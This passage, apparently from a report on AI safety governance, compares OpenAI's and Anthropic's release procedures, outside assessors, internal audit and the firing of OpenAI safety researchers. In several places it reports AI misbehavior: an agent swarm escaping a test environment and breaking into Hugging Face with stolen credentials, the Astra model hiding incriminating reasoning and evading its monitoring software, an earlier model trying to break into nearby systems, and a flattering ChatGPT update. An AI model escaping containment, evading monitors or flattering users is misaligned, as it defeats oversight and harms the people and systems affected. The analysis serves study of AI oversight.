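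Some of OpenAI's research leaders have been openly wary of commercial metrics. In August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), Mark Chen treated growth in daily users as a lagging indicator and a risk, because chasing engagement can reward flattery over accuracy. In September 2026, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). Leaders with these views are fairly good people for a head of safety to report to.

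But what leaders say about metrics can differ from how the company judges their work. OpenAI hasn't said what determines Chen's or Glaese's performance reviews or bonuses. Launch dates are product metrics too, and Chen's memo described a research organization that was training and releasing models faster. User ratings also affect research through training, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update, even if no researcher's review includes a user target.

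Research leaders also have measures of success, such as a model's scores in coding and mathematics and whether it beats Anthropic's latest. Like sales figures, these measures are quick and exact, and they help sell the model. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, capability becomes the measured task and safety the unmeasured one. Superalignment's shortage of chips shows how a safety team within research can lose out to colleagues whose results are easier to count.

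Research and product are closely linked at OpenAI. Brockman, who defended integration, was by then leading the product teams and the company's sales strategy. A source told Axios that he hoped to overtake Anthropic among business customers. His case for integration may still be right, but he was among those with the most to gain from fewer delays. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, the company's core business. That instruction gives research leaders reason to ask whether a long safety project helps the next release.

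Merging a safety team into research therefore threatens it less than merging it into product, and gives it better information. It protects the team from daily usage figures only as long as research leaders are themselves free of them. It doesn't protect the team from the race to build a stronger model, which was already taking chips from Superalignment in 2023 and 2024, when it was still a separate team.

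## Who decides on a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

A safety team can still influence releases after losing its separate place in a company, as long as the release procedure stays in force, but that influence can also pass to someone else while the team keeps its name and manager. In December 2023 OpenAI assigned the technical work under its first policy on severe risks to the Preparedness team, which reported its findings to an advisory group. By August 2026 the company and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the team still existed, but the advisory group and the procedure around it were still in place.

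### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The procedure comes from the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI last revised in April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal document from May 2026, still refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides on a launch.

The framework covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research so much that models improve themselves. It applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Flattery falls well outside that scope. OpenAI published this version of the framework nine days before it released HH, the ChatGPT update that flattered users.

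OpenAI uses two danger levels. A High model makes an existing danger much worse, for example by helping someone with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of danger, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and it needs them for a Critical model even during development. A decision then goes through six steps:

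1. A review starts when OpenAI plans to release a frontier model, builds a much more capable AI agent (even one that only its staff will use), or makes a major change to how people can use an existing model. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from several departments, settles doubtful cases.
2. Staff run automated tests and send the group a report on the model's abilities.
3. The group decides whether the model has reached a danger level. It can first ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by expert red teams.
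4. If the model has reached a level, staff write a second report on how the harm could happen, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

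The third step leaves a lot of room for judgment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of whether Astra, the company's newest model, could help a beginner with biology. Each test has a threshold score that suggests High ability. On questions about virology experiments, OpenAI set the threshold at 31 percent, about what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, and Astra scored 56 percent. On questions about published laboratory methods, Astra scored 41 percent, below the 54 percent threshold. Astra passed three of the four thresholds once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, so the company treated it as having High ability. OpenAI chose the thresholds for three new tests of Critical ability in biology after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Someone who wanted a launch could argue for a higher threshold without disputing any test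 result.

The advisory group cannot block a launch. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster." The chief executive or his delegate controls the resources for safeguards, picks the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting to launches may not be reappointed. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible. Sandhini Agarwal, the group's chair in 2025, left OpenAI a month before the framework's hardest case so far.

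The board has more power but might use it late, because the framework does not require the committee to approve a launch beforehand. OpenAI began withdrawing HH four days after its release, soon enough to end most of the flattery. Four days might be far too long for a model that helps criminals break into a power company, because they would still have access to the company's systems after OpenAI withdrew the model.

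OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

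### How long testers had

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the Preparedness team's tests of GPT-4o into a single week to launch the model in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some people testing o3, OpenAI's next major model, had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient.

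OpenAI applied the same reasoning in the framework it published that month. It wrote that it was releasing models more often than ever and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional slower, deeper studies to check those tests. A short test can still be good, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But a study of whether beginners do better in a real laboratory with a model's help can take months, so if the advisory group asks for one in the week before a launch, OpenAI would have to delay the release for a long time to run it.

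Anthropic had trouble with rushed tests too. In its October 2024 review of the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look much safer than it is. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10 percent of attempts, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

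Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six, because under the shorter interval staff had tested frequently at the expense of quality. That reason is sensible, though the change also made the rule easier to follow.

### The halt to Astra

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. The company responded with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for its newest models intended for release. On August 6 it concluded from separate tests that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

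From August 7, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules, such as running the model in an isolated environment with limited network access. Eleven days later, a significant number of the paused jobs had not resumed and the company's largest planned training run was on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large runs the company held back longest were for future versions of Astra, and that it restarted one on August 28. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra.

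On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and declared the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first announcement. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

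OpenAI did not say who ordered the halt. In all three statements it wrote only that "we" had paused the work, and it had been just as vague about the decision to release the flattering update. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to Sam Altman or his delegate. OpenAI has not published what the advisory group recommended, so it is unclear from this case whether safety staff could have stopped the work if the decision-maker had disagreed.

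One part of OpenAI's response gave staff a right to stop a job that is already running, though not to veto a launch. OpenAI's software now monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning, and alerts the safety, security and research teams if the model seems to be crossing a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced during Columbia's flight, because staff have to show that the work is safe for it to continue.

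OpenAI also began testing whether versions of Astra behaved as intended before letting staff use them widely, and a bad result could block that internal use. The check comes well before a public launch, so engineers have more time to change the model.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is debatable. For a Critical model, the framework required it to halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI could argue that it wrote new security rules within days and allowed only the work that met them. But in 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the update, which OpenAI still described as future work in August. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier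 reinforcement learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework for this. OpenAI therefore wrote the rules for its most dangerous model while waiting to release it, and also judged its own compliance.

The test results gave OpenAI some grounds for going ahead. Staff gave models very hard or impossible simulated tasks that tempted them to break into nearby systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

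Other results were worse. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor and revealed less that could incriminate it. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitoring software, one of the main safeguards the release depended on, when testers told it to. OpenAI launched Astra anyway, citing its better behavior in other tests. Six days later, it added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures in tests does not establish reliability in every setting. The public doesn't know who accepted the remaining risk, in the framework's terms.

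### Anthropic's Risk Reports and its scaling officer

At Anthropic, a second executive shares the decision with the chief executive. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, centers on a Risk Report, which covers the catastrophic dangers Anthropic considered, what its models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

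Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for training and release. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic created the Trust to elect some of its directors, and the Trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

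However, Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve the report when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies. For example, Anthropic might conclude that a model is quite dangerous but adds little to the danger from models that competitors already sell.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a review | A frontier model for release, a much stronger agent or a major change in use | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model |
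| Internal criticism | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues of the people who drafted the report |
| Decision | Chief executive or delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Board's part | Its committee can review a decision and the board can reverse it | It receives the decision afterward, with the criticism |
| If the case depends on competitors' risk | OpenAI must announce weaker safeguards and stay more protective than the competitor | The board and the Trust must approve |

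Passing on the criticism is a good idea because it lets Anthropic's directors read the objections themselves, whereas NASA's senior managers heard only a brief summary of the engineers' concerns about Columbia. At least 200 employees, around 4 percent of a company of about 5,300, also receive the full report, so it would be hard to leave out an awkward finding without anyone noticing. Before July 2026, Anthropic had promised the full version to all staff with regular security clearance. It now gives most of them a copy with a few passages removed because it thinks some information has become too sensitive to share so widely.

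However, the board and the Trust normally see all this only after the decision. The reports also follow the calendar rather than the launch schedule. If Anthropic publishes one in January and releases a stronger model in March, the scaling officer has to approve the release, and Anthropic must publish an analysis if the model is significantly more capable. But the full process of draft, criticism and report to the board might not happen again until July. A launch between reports therefore depends more on the officer than on the wider review.

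In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. The current policy doesn't name the officer or forbid them from holding another job. Kaplan understands the models far better than an outsider would, and a co-founder can probably disagree with the chief executive more safely than a junior manager can. But a chief science officer is also responsible for research that makes models more capable. Mia Glaese has a similar double role at OpenAI. A co-founder also has a great deal of money in the company and an equally strong reason to care about its survival.

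The scaling officer has unusually wide duties. Besides approving decisions on models, the officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks that major contracts are consistent with it and makes sure there are enough resources to carry it out. The officer also receives complaints that someone has broken the policy. Anthropic limits the conflict of interest in this last duty by letting staff complain anonymously, or to an executive who does not report to the officer. There must also be a way for a complaint about the officer to reach a board member.

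On paper, this officer has much more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because the chief executive needs the officer's approval. But the policy has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule on who can dismiss the officer. The lack of a dismissal rule matters because requiring the post doesn't protect the person in it, as Paul Moore found at HBOS.

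### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to a stricter rule, under which it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy.

Anthropic's main argument was that one company can't control the total risk. It wrote that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The company now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and says it can't commit to the second by itself.

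Suppose, hypothetically, that a careful company's models carry a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless company's carry 4 percent. If the risks are independent, the total is about 5 percent. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 4 percent. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the careless company's risk from 4 percent to more than about 5 percent. That could happen if, for example, the careless company gained its rival's customers and best engineers, or could no longer copy its rival's safety research.

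It might well happen, but nobody can measure it in advance, and the company making the estimate loses money if it concludes that it should pause. Every leading developer can also consider itself the careful one. If they all reason this way, none of them pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. An unconditional promise to pause therefore had some value, because competitors and governments could see that at least one company was prepared to stop first. Anthropic can reply that the promise would have achieved little if the others had kept going. It has since argued publicly for a coordinated slowdown, which fits that reasoning.

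Anthropic still promises to delay training and release in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies to a close race with one careless competitor, when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

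In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and said it would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. The chief executive and the scaling officer can still order a pause, but an engineer who wants one can no longer point to a rule that requires it. The February rewrite partly makes up for this by requiring a vote of the board and the Trust if Anthropic wants to justify a risky model by pointing to its competitors, so people with no shares in the company have to agree. This is a real check, and OpenAI's framework has nothing like it. But someone first has to decide that the comparison plays a major role in the argument, and the policy doesn't assign that decision to anyone outside management.

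Critics can also point to the timing. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. The old policy required a detailed argument about the risks of any model that crossed that threshold. Anthropic said in the rewrite that it had not yet had to choose between pausing alone and falling behind, but thought the choice likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the commitment before facing that choice, so no one could see whether it would have kept it.

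Anthropic had changed a rule shortly before a launch once before. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that standard. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question came mostly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, so a few dishonest employees made little difference. The explanation is plausible, but rewriting requirements just before a launch can have much the same effect as waiving them, which NASA managers who needed a launch could do. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and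 the company's leadership decides.

### Why the companies held models back

Both companies have restricted who can use models that are unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos only to selected organizations, to find and fix software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

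Anthropic's executives were stricter with Mythos than their written policy required. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage their users or developers, and one for automated research. None of them covers hacking by users, so the executives could also lift such a restriction without violating the policy. OpenAI had a written threshold for cyberattacks, and its August announcement cited that threshold as the reason for the new controls.

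The evidence suggests that OpenAI restricted Astra mainly because of safety findings. The test results came first, and OpenAI announced them the next day. The restrictions applied mostly to cyber work, whereas a company that was only short of chips would have limited everyone's use. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it, and the changes delayed other research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks by mistake, including some unrelated to security. Customers who built their own software on Astra would have no chance to approve such a task before it ended.

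OpenAI also had commercial reasons for caution. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its models had just attacked another company. A second attack could have cost it far more than a four-week delay. These reasons don't make the safety findings less real, but they mean the case can't show what OpenAI would do if a dangerous model threatened only people outside the company and its customers.

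The safety and commercial reasons for restricting Mythos are harder to separate. Security firms and large businesses will pay well for a tool that finds flaws before criminals do, and calling a model too dangerous for general use draws a lot of attention to the company. A small release also needs fewer chips. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else for about two months while OpenAI was working on a competing model. Penn's remark supports the safety explanation, but Penn was speaking at a launch as part of Anthropic's product management.

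These cases also give a flattering picture of both companies' release gates, because the public usually hears when a company holds back a model. A launch that the chief executive approved against the advisory group's recommendation could look like any other launch from outside. OpenAI lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but it doesn't promise to publish the recommendation.

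## Outside assessors, internal audit and legal protection

Under both companies' release procedures, safety staff advise people who can overrule them, and the public may never learn that they were overruled. One response is to strengthen the staff's position inside the company, and another is to doubt that any internal position would be strong enough.

### Can an employee be independent?

One reason to doubt that shielding works inside a company is that an employer such as OpenAI or Anthropic still decides whom to hire for its safety team, what they earn, how many chips they get and whether they keep their jobs. A separate reporting line changes which manager makes those decisions, but every manager gets their authority from the same chief executive. Staff may still own shares after launch dates are removed from their performance reviews, and even a tester without shares would lose their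 income if the company failed.

A company can also lose its critics through turnover, without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a safety team has ten members who would object to a risky launch and ten who wouldn't. If 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second leave each year, and the company hires nobody, the objectors' share falls from half to about a third in three years. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI, saying that people working on AGI safety had given up one by one.

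The argument is right about the pressure, but employees can still reach an independent judgment and put it in writing. NASA employed both officials who voted against launching Discovery, and OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults it found in its own model. However, employees lack power when the chief executive disagrees, and they lack protection if the company then wants to remove them. Outside assessors have a different employer, but they still need the company's permission to see anything.

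### Outsiders inside the companies

Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, cites an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. The problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders normally test a model. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every model in use, and nobody can check those by testing the model alone.

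In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work on these terms. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, wrote that the team's six members had company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can publish without a company veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), though Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited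 rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with agreements for four organizations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

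| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks from the company's models and practices | Close to that of the company's own risk team | No veto, but narrow redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the largest reinforcement learning run so far; a test of monitoring may follow | Versions of the model saved during that run, with its training, test and monitoring records | Independent, with redaction of confidential information |
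| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and flagged behavior, for six people over four months | Two reports, with redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of the company's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, for six weeks from early December | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
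| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's terms for METR are broader than any of OpenAI's. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

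A narrow task can be useful, because six people can't watch a whole company and a specific question is harder to evade than a general review. Within the agreed training run, METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches. But OpenAI and METR agreed on that run in advance, so the assessment might not cover a serious fault in a smaller run.

The rules about conversations with employees are more restrictive. Apollo Research can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, although it can ask for more people to be approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

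Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's assessors that the monitoring software was off for two days during training. If the assessors can find the gap in the logs, they can report it. If they can't, they have to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, they can publish only that it refused and how this limits their conclusions. The rule keeps rumors and honest mistakes out of a public report, but it also makes an employee's warning most useful when the assessors already have the records to support it.

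### Who pays, and who edits

Both companies say they want independent reports, and Amodei had said evaluators should publish "without editorial control." But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies bargained hard for significant control over publication, because they feared that assessors would carry trade secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the assessors at work.

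The fear is reasonable, since METR works at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, competitors want to know how much computing power went into a training run, and assessors need that figure to help judge how fast a model's abilities are growing.

Assessors may also have to wait before they publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked for time to fix findings first. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use at once. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce commits to warning developers of such flaws in advance but treats most problems with a model's behavior as a separate category. A model that flatters people gives attackers nothing to exploit, so there is less reason to delay publication while the company works on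 a fix.

Payment arrangements also vary. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs, supplies devices and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

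METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are worth money and that METR is not independent. Gyges cited friendships between METR's staff and employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and $10 million from a program funded by Coefficient Giving, a funder backed mainly by investors in Anthropic. Gyges's more practical objection was that Anthropic, unlike a bank with its regulator, can end the arrangement at any time.

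METR's ties haven't stopped it from criticizing Anthropic in public. The objection about access is harder to answer. An assessor who expects to be invited back has a reason to soften a harsh finding, as does a tester thinking about promotion. The right to report refused requests helps, because a company that shuts assessors out must expect readers to learn of it. Transluce has that right, and it can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions, so a warning can reach the board without first passing through management.

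There are also very few people who can do this work. METR told reporters it had about 35 employees, so the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of its staff, or roughly one for every 880 Anthropic employees. One proposal reported by Reuters would bar assessors from working inside two companies at once. That would protect secrets, but companies could not share the few available experts at the same time. Accenture could add capacity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

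### What METR's reviews changed

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before METR staff began working inside the company. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey about how people used the model.

In its review that May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

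The miscount is the easiest fault to understand, but the small sample probably mattered more. Suppose a company surveys 20 people and reports that all 20 said a model couldn't replace a researcher, when one of them had skipped the question. Correcting the count from 20 to 19 only raises the highest plausible share of all users who would say yes from 14 to 15 percent. Narrowing that range much would require a larger survey.

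METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. Some of that evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on non-public material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions, which allowed closer examination of the argument than the published report alone would have. But the review mainly improved the reasoning about a model that customers were already using.

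The next disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August the company told the public that it was doing so, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

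Both descriptions of 1.97 are true, but they give very different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the August report would have had little reason to suspect this.

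Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its estimate on a larger study, for which the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to tell whether the real figure is above or below two. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

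METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it had to leave out. The public therefore got a valuable second opinion from people who had seen the evidence, but has to take it largely on trust. The opinion also came 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered.

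### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI later fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the firings were connected with METR.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report from October 9, gives both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and that nobody had given him more details. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI monitorable, believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove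 sensitive details before sharing material. They also warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The two accounts are partly compatible, because someone can share information for the sake of safety and still break a reasonable confidentiality rule. OpenAI had a legitimate complaint if Korbak gave METR a document it had no right to see, but not if he answered an investigator's questions more frankly than his managers liked. OpenAI hasn't said which policies the researchers broke, what information was involved or whether all three did the same thing. It also hasn't said whether anyone independent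 of management reviewed the investigation. Paul Moore's dismissal from HBOS remains in dispute for a similar reason, since the firm that cleared the bank was also its auditor.

Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, its remaining staff have learned that a safety researcher can lose his job over how he talks to an outside assessor, without a public explanation of what is allowed. The November agreements make this somewhat clearer by specifying whom Apollo's assessors may talk to. They also mean that OpenAI will find out if anyone not on the approved list approaches those assessors about anything of substance. A cautious employee might therefore keep a concern from the assessors, who then couldn't report it.

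### Auditors who answer to the board

In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies have internal auditors who report to the board of directors and are organizationally independent of senior management. Banks already have internal auditors as the third of their three lines of defense. In AI companies, the auditors would examine whether the company's way of finding and controlling risks works and tell the board, but they would not replace the safety team.

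An auditor might compare the records of a company's last ten releases with its written policy. The auditor would check whether the safety report reached the decision-maker before the decision, whether anyone changed a danger threshold after seeing a model's score, and whether testers got the computing time they were supposed to have. An auditor could have checked OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to the Superalignment team by comparing the team's usage with the company's total, and the board would then have known about the shortage while the team still existed.

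Schuett gives two further reasons. Directors often depend on executives for information about the risks, and auditors would give them another source. Auditors could also receive complaints from whistleblowers. An employee worried about a training run could go to someone inside the company who does not answer to the executive responsible for the run, and would not need to share secrets with outsiders.

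The independence of internal audit depends on who controls the auditors. Under the usual professional standards, the board approves the head auditor's appointment, removal and budget, so a chief executive who dislikes a finding can't quietly remove the person who made it. A company could give the head of its safety team the same protection, although that person has to work with engineers every day and so needs closer ties to management than an auditor does.

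Auditors are employees too, and company shares would tempt them as much as anyone else. They would need to understand AI well enough to notice when a test is too easy, and people who do are already scarce. The greatest danger is that they check only whether staff followed the rules. An auditor who did this for the flattering ChatGPT update would have found that it had passed every safety test that could block a launch. A better auditor would have noticed that OpenAI's written rules discouraged flattery but no test measured it. Dodd-Frank's results for banks are also a warning, because a board that doesn't want to hear about problems can appoint an auditor who won't report them.

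Few AI companies had promised anything like this by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

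The researchers graded companies' written policies, so a company that scored zero may still have internal auditors. Some may employ auditors who look mainly at finances, or who check safety without a public commitment to do so. A company could also score well by describing auditors who have no influence. Still, a written commitment gives employees and outsiders something to hold the company to. The researchers also found that a company could reach 52 percent by adopting the best practices already in the twelve policies, so companies could close much of the gap without new ideas.

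### What the law protects

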